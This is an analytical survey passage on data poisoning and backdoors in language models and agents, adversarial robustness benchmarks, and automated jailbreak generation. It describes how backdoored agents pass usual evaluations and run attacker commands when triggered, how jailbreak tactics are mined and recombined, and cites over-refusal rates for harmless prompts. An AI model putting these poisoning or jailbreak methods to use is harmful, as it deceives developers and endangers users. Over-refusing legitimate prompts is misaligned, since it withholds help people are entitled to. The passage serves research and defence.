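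Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, held the number of poisoned documents fixed instead. They pretrained 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They used an existing backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, rose by more than 50.

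With 250 poisoned documents, the rise in perplexity exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a share about 22 times smaller. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switches the model's language from English to German. It also held in fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

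The estimated number of documents an attacker needs to poison the 13-billion-parameter model had dropped from about 155,000 to 250, although nobody had observed a new attack or invented a stronger one. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats from generative AI, reports that the International AI Safety Report treated the finding as evidence against the intuition that larger datasets dilute poison.

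The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues say that more complex ones might need more data. They didn't test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. They state that they did not demonstrate a successful end-to-end attack. It is also uncertain whether the number stays constant for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that sensitivity to poison depends on a model's size and how far its training has progressed.

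### From a web page to a working agent

Souly and colleagues placed their documents directly in the training data. An outsider's text would first have to get past the crawler and the developer's filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text in public comment sections would do so. They multiplied three probabilities, each conditional on the step before:

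$$P(\text{included}) = \underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{crawler keeps the text}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{text passes the filters}} \approx 0.0013.$$

At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to post on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the final data. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could manage this. But their calculation assumes the attacker can post on every page with a comment section, and they simulated the posting to avoid harming anyone. Moderators and spam filters would presumably lower the rate. Graf and colleagues also examined online advertisements and found that this route fails because the main text of the advertisements never reaches the crawler's output.

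The 250 and the 0.13% are also hard to combine because they come from different kinds of text. Graf and colleagues measured survival for question-and-answer pairs of about 37 words. The documents in the earlier experiment contained hundreds of tokens of gibberish, which a quality filter might well catch. Some developers also have a language model rewrite their training text. In one test, this rewriting removed the signal from gibberish-type attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims meant to change a model's beliefs. The gibberish attack behind the best-known figure, 250, may therefore be among the easier ones to filter out, while plain falsehoods may be among the harder.

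The evidence is mixed on whether clean post-training removes the effects of poisoning better in larger models. Graf and colleagues trained models to favour one company over a competitor, and found that clean post-training removed more of this bias in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend for backdoors in agents that run commands on a computer. After clean post-training, the best attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, 51.9% with 1.7 billion and 92.7% with 4 billion.

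The difference may arise because ordinary post-training data contain many sentences that could weaken a general preference, but hardly any that contain a backdoor's trigger. The two teams also measured different things. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the agent ran the attacker's command in at least one of 32 tries. A rate of 92.7% on that measure could reflect a success rate as low as about 8% per try.

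The 92.7% rate also depends on how the trigger reaches the agent. Hu and colleagues obtained it with a trigger that could occur in a user's ordinary work. The rate for the same model was 10.5% with a trigger that the attacker would have to plant where the agent reads. Backdoor attacks usually require the attacker to control later inputs, but the more successful attack in this study did not.

These results show that backdoors can survive post-training and can involve actions as well as text, which removes one of the main doubts about the earlier pretraining study. They don't show that 250 documents are enough to create such backdoors. The headline rates required 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set, or 100 million tokens, while 250 of the earlier documents contain 420,000 tokens. At the lowest share tested, about 500,000 tokens, the 4-billion-parameter model still ran the attacker's command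 some of the time.

### Incidents before and during 2026

Cinà and colleagues say that people already carry out poisoning in practice. Their examples show that they mean something different by poisoning from Carlini and colleagues, whom they seem to contradict. Users of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations, taught it offensive statements. Extremists uploaded mislabelled pictures so that Google's image search would return antisemitic results. These people supplied bad material to a system that learned from it or indexed it, without needing a hidden trigger, imperceptible changes to pixels or knowledge of the model.

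*Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a public campaign that asks website owners to feed faulty computer code to AI companies' crawlers. The campaign's stated aim is to damage AI models in general, which makes it an attempt at indiscriminate poisoning. Nobody has shown that it has affected any model, and companies may be able to filter out the faulty code.

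AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports on a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that discusses data poisoning, and on coordinated groups that plant false stories for AI systems to pick up. DuckDuckGo's AI search summary once repeated a planted story that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This may not have been data poisoning, because a search summary can draw on pages retrieved when the question is asked, and the report doesn't show that the story had entered any model's training data.

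Of the attacks studied, planted false claims like those Graf and colleagues tested most resemble these incidents. Like the people in the older cases, the campaigners use ordinary-looking text and have many participants but little technical knowledge. A group of that size also makes posting on 190,000 pages more plausible, although most followers of a discussion group probably never post. None of these cases resembles the image attacks in the 2021 benchmark or a backdoor in an agent.

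### Dismissing the threat and exaggerating it

The lack of recorded backdoors is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed one. Suppose a search would find an existing attack with probability $d$ and never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds that an attack exists by $1-d$, which cuts them by 90% if $d$ is 0.9 but by only 10% if $d$ is 0.1.

Carlini and colleagues ran one search that had a fairly good chance of finding a real attack. They looked for domains whose owner and images had both changed since the datasets appeared. In a collection of 3.3 million images, only one domain clearly fitted, and it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M. This is reasonable evidence that one kind of attack had not been carried out on these two datasets by 2022, but the search did not cover comment sections or text.

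For backdoors in finished models, $d$ is probably much lower. The poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained scored within a point of clean ones on general tests, and almost never ran the attacker's command when the trigger was absent. A company that ran only its usual evaluations would have seen nothing wrong. Malware archives exist because victims or scanners eventually notice what malicious files do, whereas a backdoor that nobody has triggered leaves little to collect. It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss backdoors because no one has reported any. The mistake could also be expensive, since removing poison from pretraining data may require training the model again from the start.

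The 2021 benchmark shows how a company could make the opposite mistake. A company that took the 86% for Clean-Label Backdoor at face value might have spent heavily on defending against an attack that ordinary training methods reduced to 1%. Precautions can also throw away usable data. When Carlini and colleagues checked hashes on the 3.3-million-image collection five years after its release, 2.9 million images were still online but only 1.1 million matched exactly. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, even though images often change for harmless reasons such as resizing.

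Laboratory results can justify some precautions even when no attack has been recorded. Keeping a record of where training text came from and retesting a model after ordinary changes to its training both require few resources. Discarding more than half of a dataset, or building a defence against one particular trigger, requires better evidence that somebody will use the attack.

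## Testing against kinds of attack absent from training

Researchers who study poisoning invent attacks because they have few real ones to copy. Researchers can also invent attacks when many are already known, to test a defence against a kind it wasn't trained on. Two evaluations were designed to do this, one with distorted photographs and one with toxic comments. Image classifiers trained to resist a standard attack reached at best about half the robustness they would have gained from training on the new attacks. Generators of toxic comments seldom produced one that both fooled a classifier and contained a new type of harm. Both results depend a good deal on what the researchers counted as new.

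### How the image attacks were built

Most research on hardened image classifiers limits the attacker in one of two ways. In an $L_\infty$ attack, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than a set amount. In an $L_2$ attack, the limit applies to the sum of the squared changes, so some pixels can change more if others change less. Researchers usually train a defence on one of these attacks and test it on the same one. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) argues that real attackers follow neither limit and keep changing their methods. Online advertisers, for example, alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers built for earlier ads.

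Kang and colleagues designed four new attacks. Two imitate fog and snow, one covers the picture with a textured pattern called Gabor noise, and one alters the picture in its compressed JPEG form. They added two existing attacks, one that warps the image (Elastic) and one that limits the sum of all pixel changes ($L_1$). A search that follows the classifier's gradient sets each attack's parameters, such as the intensity of the snowflakes. The resulting snow was fainter than heavy random snow but caused more mistakes.

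The attacks also had to be of comparable strength, since thick fog would lower accuracy more than slight warping whatever the defence. Kang and colleagues calibrated each attack against models trained on that same attack. The weakest setting was the largest distortion that such a model handled about as well as unaltered images. The strongest was the smallest distortion that either pushed the model's accuracy below 25% or confused people. They then chose six strengths in this range that matched the difficulty of the $L_\infty$ attack as closely as possible. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), which announced the work, warns that too narrow a range can reverse the conclusions. For example, one model trained on $L_2$ attacks seemed to resist warping until the warping became strong.

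The score for attack $A$, called unforeseen attack robustness, is

$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}.$$

Here $\text{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k)$ is the tested model's accuracy under the attack at strength $\varepsilon_k$, and $\text{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)$ is the best accuracy that training on $A$ itself achieved at that strength. A score near 100 means the defence did about as well as one whose developers knew the attack in advance.

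### How far the defences fell

In the paper's June 2020 revision, Kang and colleagues report on 48 hardened models trained to sort photographs into 100 classes. The last column shows the average score across the six held-out attacks.

| Training attack | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Score against $L_\infty$ | Average score, held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| $L_\infty$, strength 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
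| $L_\infty$, strength 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| $L_\infty$, strength 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| $L_2$, strength 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ together | 68.4 | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Increasing the strength of the $L_\infty$ attacks used in training from 4 to 16 raised the score against $L_\infty$ by 17 points but lowered the average score against the held-out attacks by almost 5. A developer who tested only on $L_\infty$ would have picked the model that did worse on average against the held-out attacks. Training on both standard attacks together took twice as much compute as $L_2$ training and added 0.2 points.

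$L_2$ training more than tripled the average score, so Kang and colleagues seem too pessimistic in concluding that existing defences "provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks". The $L_1$ attack is mathematically close to the training attacks, so it was hardly unforeseen, but the $L_2$ models also improved substantially against warping, snow and Gabor noise, though not against fog. Training without any attacks also gave some protection. AugMix, which mixes randomly altered copies of each training image, raised the average from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing ordinary accuracy.

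### Later versions and successors

In 2023 Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues published a heavily revised version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, with 19 attacks. The main score became a model's average accuracy under eight of them. On the full ImageNet dataset, a normally trained ResNet-50 scored 1.6%. $L_\infty$ training raised this to 10.0%, and $L_2$ training still did better, at 13.9%. The $L_2$ training also cut accuracy on unaltered images from 76.1% to 56.1%.

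When Kaufmann and colleagues ran the attacks with random settings instead of searching for harmful ones, the ranking of the same two models reversed, with the ordinary model scoring 55.2% and the $L_2$ model 43.2%. Hardening helped against snow chosen to do the most harm but hurt against random snow. A developer therefore needs to know whether the system will face deliberate attacks or only bad weather.

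The best of their ImageNet models, DINOv2, scored 27.7% without any training on attacks, but this score may overstate its robustness. Against $L_\infty$ changes, DINOv2 kept 15.3% accuracy when the researchers searched with PGD, the standard gradient method, but 0% when they used a stronger search called AutoAttack. A hardened ResNet-50 fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The eight attacks in the main score were new to DINOv2, but they may still be a weak test of it because they also search with PGD, and a stronger search might lower its score.

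The 2023 results were more favorable to training on several known attacks. On CIFAR-10, a method that learns to generate varied training noise scored 51.1%, compared with 39.8% for $L_\infty$ training alone. But $L_\infty$ training on a much larger set of generated images scored 51.5%, so a defender may gain as much from adding images as from adding kinds of attack.

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defences on CIFAR-10 against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Like Kang and colleagues, they compared each defence with a model trained directly on the attack. The best average score was 67.76 out of 100, but the best worst-case score was 3.30. For every defence, at least one attack left almost none of the accuracy that direct training would have provided. The three defences with the best worst-case scores ranked fourth to sixth on average. The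 true worst case may be even lower than 3.30 because, as Dai and colleagues point out, infinitely many possible attacks leave a picture's class unchanged.

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) still describes most defences as tied to one predefined threat, and finds that robustness learned at one attack strength carries over poorly to others. Another approach is to clean an image before classifying it. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) proposes one such method and reports that it generalises well to unseen attacks. But when the attack changed and the limit on pixel changes stayed the same, hardened models generalised better than earlier cleaning methods.

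### A bound on the gap between assumed and true attacks

These benchmarks measure how much robustness carries over to particular attacks. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked when a defender should expect it to carry over at all. They describe a threat model as a rule $N$ that gives, for each input $x$, the set $N(x)$ of versions the attacker may submit, including $x$ itself. The learner trains against a source threat model $S$, and the real attacker uses a target threat model $T$, which contains everything in $S$ and more. (If the attacker abandons the old attacks, the learner can still put them in $T$, which only makes the estimate more cautious.) The risk of a classifier $f$ under $N$ is

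$$L_N(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{x' \in N(x)} \ell(f(x'), y),$$

where $y$ is the correct label and the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the output is. This is the worst loss the attacker can cause on each input, averaged over inputs. The learner can calculate only $\hat{L}_S(f)$, the same average over the training examples and the assumed attacks. The shortfall has two parts:

$$L_T(f) - \hat{L}_S(f) = \big[L_T(f) - L_S(f)\big] + \big[L_S(f) - \hat{L}_S(f)\big].$$

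Collecting more inputs usually shrinks the second bracket, which comes from the learner's limited sample. The first bracket can remain however many inputs the learner collects, because it comes from assuming too few attacks.

To bound the first bracket, Dai and colleagues split the classifier into a part $h$ that turns the input into features and a part $g$ that turns features into a decision. They define the variation of the features as

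$$V(h, N) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{x_1, x_2 \in N(x)} \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert_2.$$

In words, this is how far apart the attacker can push the features of two versions of the same input, on average. The bound is then

$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \le \rho\,\sigma\, V(h, T).$$

The constant $\sigma$ limits how much the output of $g$ can change per unit of change in the features, and $\rho$ limits how much the loss can change per unit of change in the output. The most damaging input in $S(x)$ also belongs to $T(x)$, so on average its features can differ from those of the most damaging input in $T(x)$ by at most the variation. The two constants convert this limit into a limit on the difference in loss.

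Calculating $V(h,T)$ requires knowing $T$, which is the thing the defender lacks. Dai and colleagues therefore introduce an expansion function $s$, which rises with its argument, equals 0 at 0, and satisfies $V(h,T) \le s(V(h,S))$ for every $h$ the learner might choose. If such a function exists,

$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \le \rho\,\sigma\, s\big(V(h, S)\big).$$

The defender can measure $V(h,S)$ and train the model to reduce it, which lowers the bound for every $T$ that has an expansion function. But the defender still can't quantify the remaining risk, because the measurement on $S$ doesn't determine $s$. Suppose that $\rho\sigma = 1$ and the measured variation is 0.1. If $s$ doubles its argument, the unforeseen attacks add at most 0.2 to the loss. If $s$ multiplies its argument by 100, the limit is 10, which is probably too high to be useful.

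For some targets no expansion function exists. If a model's features never react to the assumed attacks but do react to something in $T$, then $s(0)$ would have to be both zero and more than zero. Dai and colleagues prove that a suitable function exists when the features are linear, both threat models limit pixel changes in the standard ways, and a mild condition holds. For neural networks, they compared the variation under $S$ and $T$ in 315 saved models and found that a linear function of the variation under $S$, with a fairly small slope, bounded the variation under $T$. However, they had to choose $T$ before they could draw this line. They also warn that the bound can be loose and may predict the loss poorly even when it holds.

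The practical advice that follows from the bound has worked better than the bound itself. Adding a penalty for variation to $L_\infty$ training on CIFAR-10 raised one model's accuracy against a combined set of attacks from 2.48% to 12.59%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 82.83% to 72.91%. Kaufmann and colleagues later added the penalty to another hardening method and tested the result on their own attacks. The penalty raised the score against those attacks from 26.2% to 29.5% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 75.0% to 69.4%.

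### Generating new types of toxic comment

In the image studies, researchers invented the new attacks by hand. In *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) asked whether a program could invent such attacks. Their target was the toxicity classifier of Perspective API, a free service that scores comments. A generator receives toxic comments and must write new toxic comments that the classifier passes as harmless and that contain a type of harm missing from the originals.

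The comments came from a public collection in which crowd workers had marked five types of harm: insults, threats, obscenity, sexually explicit content and attacks on a person's identity. Lal and colleagues held out one type at a time and gave each generator 25 toxic comments without it. Adversarial success is the share of the output that fools the classifier. Dimensional diversity is the share that belongs to the held-out type, as judged by PaLM 2, a Google language model. A third score counts only comments that meet both conditions. Averaged over the five types, the main results in percent were:

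| Generator | Fooled the classifier | Held-out type | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet (replaces words with synonyms) | 14.4 | 20.4 | 0.4 |
| Polyjuice (rewrites with GPT-2, an early language model) | 44.3 | 9.5 | 1.8 |
| Discover-Adapt (picks a type of harm, then rewrites with PaLM 2) | 26.7 | 18.0 | 3.2 |

The paper's headline figure of 5% is Discover-Adapt's result for identity attacks, the best of its five results. Polyjuice reached 5.4% on threats. Each score comes from repeated samples of 50 comments, where 5% is only two or three comments per sample, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

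Swapping words mostly failed to fool the classifier, probably because it leaves the rest of a hostile sentence unchanged. Language models were much better at disguising a comment but tended to keep its original type of harm. The clearest case is Self-Refine, in which PaLM 2 explains why a comment is toxic and then uses the explanation to hide the toxicity. With identity attacks held out, 57.2% of its comments fooled the classifier and 3.8% were identity attacks, but none of those identity attacks fooled it.

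Discover-Adapt was meant to fix this by choosing a type of harm before rewriting a comment. In the main version, it chose from a list that PaLM 2 had written. Sometimes it only paraphrased the original, and sometimes it ignored the chosen type, particularly when that type had little to do with the original.

The two goals, fooling the classifier and containing the held-out type, also seem to conflict. If they were independent, the rate of comments achieving both would equal the product of the two separate rates. The actual rate was lower in all 15 combinations of generator and type in the main results. For Discover-Adapt on obscenity, it was 1.2%, compared with a product of 5.7%. Presumably, a comment obscene enough for the judge to detect is also easy for the classifier to detect.

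### Who decides that a category is new

PaLM 2 classified which comments counted as new. On test samples in which half the comments had a given type of harm, it was right 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the type. If its errors were evenly split between false positives and false negatives, it would have wrongly labeled about 24% of comments without insults as insults, which equals WordNet's diversity score for insults. For threats the error rate would be 21%, and WordNet scored 18%. Replacing a word with a synonym can hardly turn an insult into a threat, so much of WordNet's apparent diversity may be PaLM 2's error. The same may be true of Discover-Adapt for every type except identity attacks, where it scored 26% against an expected error of 16%. Lal and colleagues don't give separate false positive rates, so this is only a rough check.

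Lal and colleagues removed the held-out type from the example comments, but they didn't retrain the classifier without it. None of the five types was new to PaLM 2 either, and its list of 25 kinds of toxicity includes threats, racism and sexism. The experiment therefore measured whether a generator could produce comments in a category that people had already named. A comment with a harm outside the five types would not have counted as novel.

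Lal and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between categories are subjective. Splitting identity attacks into racism and sexism, for example, could make an old attack count as new even though its text is unchanged. Jailbreak generators that reward diversity have the same problem.

Kang and colleagues avoided part of this problem, since their attacks were absent from the defences' training. But they chose the attacks partly for convenience, wanting ones that run fast, suit gradient search and work on any picture. They passed over stickers on stop signs and altered eyeglass frames, which require physical objects and apply only to certain images. OpenAI's announcement gives stickers and fake eyeglasses as its examples of attacks that designers might not foresee. Someone trying to fool one face-recognition system doesn't need a method that works on other kinds of pictures.

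There is better evidence that the image attacks are feasible than that anyone will use them. Kaufmann and colleagues found that people correctly named 91.2% of the attacked images and 95.4% of unaltered ones, so the attacked images mostly remained recognisable. It is less clear whether models that withstand invented distortions also withstand real changes. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) cites earlier work on models trained from scratch, in which robustness to common synthetic distortions correlated only weakly with robustness to natural shifts in the data.

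A failure on an invented attack is easier to interpret than a pass, because it shows a weakness that somebody could exploit, while a pass shows much less about what a different attacker might do. Testing on whole collections of attacks that other people made would at least keep the defence's developers from choosing which attacks to test.

The choice of attacks can change which defence ranks first. Kaufmann and colleagues define robustness as average accuracy over the attackers a system will meet, then give their eight attacks equal weight because nobody knows the real proportions. On this measure, DINOv2 scores 27.7% and ViT-base, a hardened model, scores 25.8%. On Kaleidoscope, an attack that covers the picture with coloured polygons, DINOv2 scores 46.2% and ViT-base 8.1%. Without Kaleidoscope, ViT-base would lead by 28.3% to 25.1%.

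## Generating jailbreaks from observed tactics or from written rules

Most jailbreak generators start with a given harm and vary how the attacker asks for it. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a generator that collects tactics from real conversations with chatbots and recombines them. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a language model is given a written safety policy and no human strategies. Both generators produced fluent attacks that usually succeeded on a standard benchmark, but neither team measured how closely its attacks resembled real jailbreaks.

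### Mining and recombining tactics

WildTeaming drew on conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged in two public chatbot logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. It kept the prompts that drew a harmful response from a model with light safety training, about 16,850 in all. The researchers read roughly 200 by hand and identified 35 tactics, then had GPT-4 look for these and any others in the whole set. GPT-4 found 105,438 instances, and the researchers grouped those with similar definitions into 5,688 clusters.

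These are observed attacks, but the selection excludes any that failed against one fairly weak model and any where the moderation tool flagged neither the prompt nor the response.

The total of 5,688 clusters is also hard to interpret. LMSYS alone yielded 2,526 clusters and WildChat 3,903, so if the clustering treated the combined data in the same way, only about 741 clusters appeared in both logs. The small overlap may mean that users know many more tactics than either log recorded, or that GPT-4 defined the same tactic in several ways and the clusters overcount. The paper contrasts its total with much smaller ones from other sources, such as 162 clusters from PAIR, an earlier generator in which one language model repeatedly revises its attacks on another. But the PAIR count comes from 400 prompts, and a collection of only 666 human-written templates yielded 510 clusters. Larger samples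 yield more clusters, so a fair comparison needs samples of equal size.

In the second stage, a language model rewrites a plain harmful request using a few tactics drawn mostly at random. Two classifiers then discard attacks that have drifted off topic or lost their harmful content. *WildTeaming at Scale* tests the results on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. Besides the ordinary attack success rate, it reports

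$$\text{ASR}_{30}^{\times 5} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \text{ASR}_{30}^{@i},$$

where $\text{ASR}_{30}^{@i}$ is the share of requests for which a generator finds at least $i$ different successful attacks in 30 tries. Two attacks count as different if the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) is below 0.75. A generator that always finds one attack and never a second scores 20%.

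| Model attacked | Generator | Success (%) | $\text{ASR}_{30}^{\times 5}$ (%) | Perplexity | Similarity, all successes | Tactic clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | WildTeaming | 93.1 | 88.1 | 8.65 | 0.527 | 55 |
| Vicuna 7B | PAIR | 94.3 | 59.5 | 9.42 | 0.530 | 27 |
| Vicuna 7B | AutoDAN | 89.3 | 19.4 | 13.74 | 0.969 | 36 |
| Vicuna 7B | GCG | 89.9 | – | 4,062.57 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | WildTeaming | 79.9 | 60.1 | 8.13 | 0.530 | 39 |
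| GPT-4 | PAIR | 78.6 | 44.9 | 9.33 | 0.538 | 29 |

AutoDAN evolves its attacks from human-written jailbreaks, while GCG searches using the model's gradient and often produces gibberish. By the ordinary measure of success, the four generators perform almost equally well on Vicuna, but AutoDAN almost never found a second attack. The paper's headline claim of up to 4.6 times more diverse successes roughly matches the comparison with AutoDAN. The largest gain over PAIR was about 1.5 times.

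Different measures of diversity give different results. AutoDAN's successful attacks were nearly identical by embedding similarity but contained more tactic clusters than PAIR's. WildTeaming and PAIR had almost the same similarity across all successes, although WildTeaming used twice as many clusters on Vicuna.

The researchers gave up a little variety for a higher success rate by including one fixed tactic in every attack. When they dropped this rule in a smaller test, the ordinary success rate fell from 95.1% to 92.7% and $\text{ASR}_{30}^{\times 5}$ fell from 86.8% to 80.5%. The second measure fell even though the tactics became more varied, because it counts only attacks that work.

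The paper measures closeness to human writing by perplexity, as computed by Vicuna. Perplexity separates WildTeaming's sentences from GCG's gibberish, but it is a poor guide beyond that because language models tend to write more predictably than people do. WildTeaming's lower score than PAIR's therefore doesn't show that its attacks are more like human writing. The comparison includes only generators, although the researchers had thousands of real jailbreaks whose perplexity would have been a useful reference.

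### What the harmless look-alikes added

The researchers then used the generator to build WildJailbreak, a training set of about 262,000 prompts with responses. It contains 82,728 jailbreaks and 78,706 harmless prompts written in the same disguised style. The rest are undisguised, with 50,050 harmful requests and 50,050 harmless ones that sound harmful, such as a question about killing bacteria. Language models wrote all the prompts and responses, so the "wild" in the name refers to the tactics.

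They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general instructions plus different parts of this set. The table gives the share of jailbreaks that succeeded, for new jailbreaks from the same generator and for human-written "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompts. The last column gives the share of disguised harmless prompts that the model refused.

| Added to general training data | New WildTeaming jailbreaks (%) | DAN jailbreaks (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
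|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.0 | 66.0 | 0.8 |
| Jailbreaks only | 1.0 | 44.3 | 54.8 |
| Jailbreaks and disguised harmless prompts | 2.5 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| Both harmful parts | 0.2 | 36.7 | 54.4 |
| All four parts | 1.7 | 14.0 | 1.6 |

Without the harmless prompts, the model predictably learned to refuse anything in the disguised style. More surprisingly, adding harmless prompts also cut the success rate of DAN jailbreaks from 44.3% to 16.0%. Perhaps a model trained only on jailbreaks can do well by recognising WildTeaming's style, which helps little against jailbreaks from other sources. Once harmless prompts share that style, the model has to attend to the request. This explanation is a guess that fits the numbers well, but the size of the training set may also have differed between rows.

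The training data still needed to include plain requests. The model trained only on disguised prompts complied with 20.8% of HarmBench's plain harmful requests, compared with 3.1% for the model trained on all four parts.

### Starting from a policy

Hu and colleagues object to benchmarks like HarmBench because a fixed list of requests can't cover every harm, and a developer can train a model to refuse the listed ones. They instead start from the 14 categories in the policy of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, generates thousands of candidate attacks from one category's description. The target, Llama 3.1 8B, answers each candidate five times, and the candidate counts as successful only if Llama Guard classifies all five answers as unsafe. In the fine-tuned version, they then train Gemma on pairs of more and less successful candidates.

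The instructions contain no human strategies, but Gemma learned from a huge body of human text, which presumably includes discussions of jailbreaks. The policy also determines which harms the generator looks for, so a developer can add a new harm by writing a paragraph, without collecting examples.

Coverage is the share of categories in which more than 10% of candidates succeed, not counting near-copies. Diversity is the number of distinct topics among 1,000 successful prompts per category. If there are fewer than 1,000 successes, the researchers count topics among those they have, so a low success rate can lower the diversity score as well. Fidelity is

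$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{\text{PPL}_{\mathcal{D}}}{\text{PPL}_p},$$

where $P$ is the number of categories, $\text{PPL}_p$ is the perplexity of the generated prompts in category $p$, and $\text{PPL}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the perplexity of real user prompts. A small language model trained on real prompts computes both. A score of 0.5 means, roughly, that the generated prompts are twice as surprising as real ones.

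The real prompts come from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. Most of those users were presumably not attacking ChatGPT, so fidelity measures resemblance to ordinary prompts. A real jailbreak from WildChat might well score badly.

On HarmBench, the version without fine-tuning had a success rate of 99.5% against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each request, the researchers sent the 30 best of 1,000 candidates and counted a success if any worked. They also used a different judge and different target models from *WildTeaming at Scale*, so these figures don't show which design is better.

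### What "Pareto optimal" means here

A generator is Pareto optimal if nobody can improve it on one goal without making it worse on another. Hu and colleagues conclude that their fine-tuned generator achieves this. These are their main results on the policy test:

| Gemma 3 fine-tuned for | Coverage (%) | Success (%) | Topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.3 | 21.1 | 196.1 | 0.475 |
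| Success | 92.9 | 56.2 | 181.9 | 0.433 |
| Success and diversity | 85.9 | 52.5 | 346.4 | 0.436 |
| Success and fidelity | 85.9 | 50.9 | 169.2 | 0.553 |
| All three | 85.9 | 48.4 | 321.0 | 0.506 |

(With 14 categories, 85.9 is probably a slip for 85.7, or 12 of 14.)

The last row beats the first on every measure, so the original generator was not Pareto optimal. The new one may not be either, since some other method might beat it on every measure. None of the four fine-tuned versions beats another on all four measures, but this could happen whether or not they lie on the true frontier. The results better support the phrase "a path to" Pareto optimality in the paper's subtitle than a claim to have reached it.

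Fidelity and success do seem to trade off. Training for fidelity as well as success raised fidelity from 0.433 to 0.553, but success fell by 5.3 points and the jailbreaks covered one fewer category and about 13 fewer topics. Success and diversity fell again when the researchers added fidelity training to the diverse version. They report no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be noise, but success fell every time they added fidelity training.

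The trade-off between fidelity and success depends on the method, though. The researchers also tried steering Gemma towards ordinary prompts as it wrote, without fine-tuning it. The stronger setting raised fidelity by only 0.023 and cut success from 21.1% to 12.6%. Fine-tuning had a much smaller trade-off, so a better method might reduce it further. The fidelity gain from fine-tuning may be somewhat inflated, because the same small language model chose the training examples and computed the final score.

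Removing near-duplicates from the training pairs almost doubled the number of topics and lowered success by only 3.7 points, while fidelity barely changed. On these figures, a generator can explore many more topics without sounding less like an ordinary user. Hu and colleagues measured neither novelty nor resemblance to observed attacks, so the results don't show how those two trade off.

They suggest sensible uses for the different settings. A developer looking for unknown risks would favour coverage, one collecting training data would favour diversity, and one estimating how often a product will fail with real users would favour fidelity. If that last developer has records of observed attacks, fidelity to those would be a better target.

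The generator was also retested as the target went through two rounds of safety training on successful attacks. Before each retest, the generator was fine-tuned again on the updated target. Its success rate fell from 48.4% to 39.4%, and the number of topics fell from 321 to 306. Without fine-tuning, the generator's success rate fell from 21.1% to 13.7%.

### Why generators repeat themselves

Training a generator to succeed tends to make it repetitive. In the table above, fine-tuning for success nearly tripled the success rate but reduced the number of topics. In reinforcement learning, the usual method samples a group of attacks on one request and makes the above-average ones more likely. If one pattern works early, the next group contains more of it and fewer alternatives to learn from. When success is the only reward, the generator gets the same reward for ten copies of a working attack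 as for ten different working attacks.

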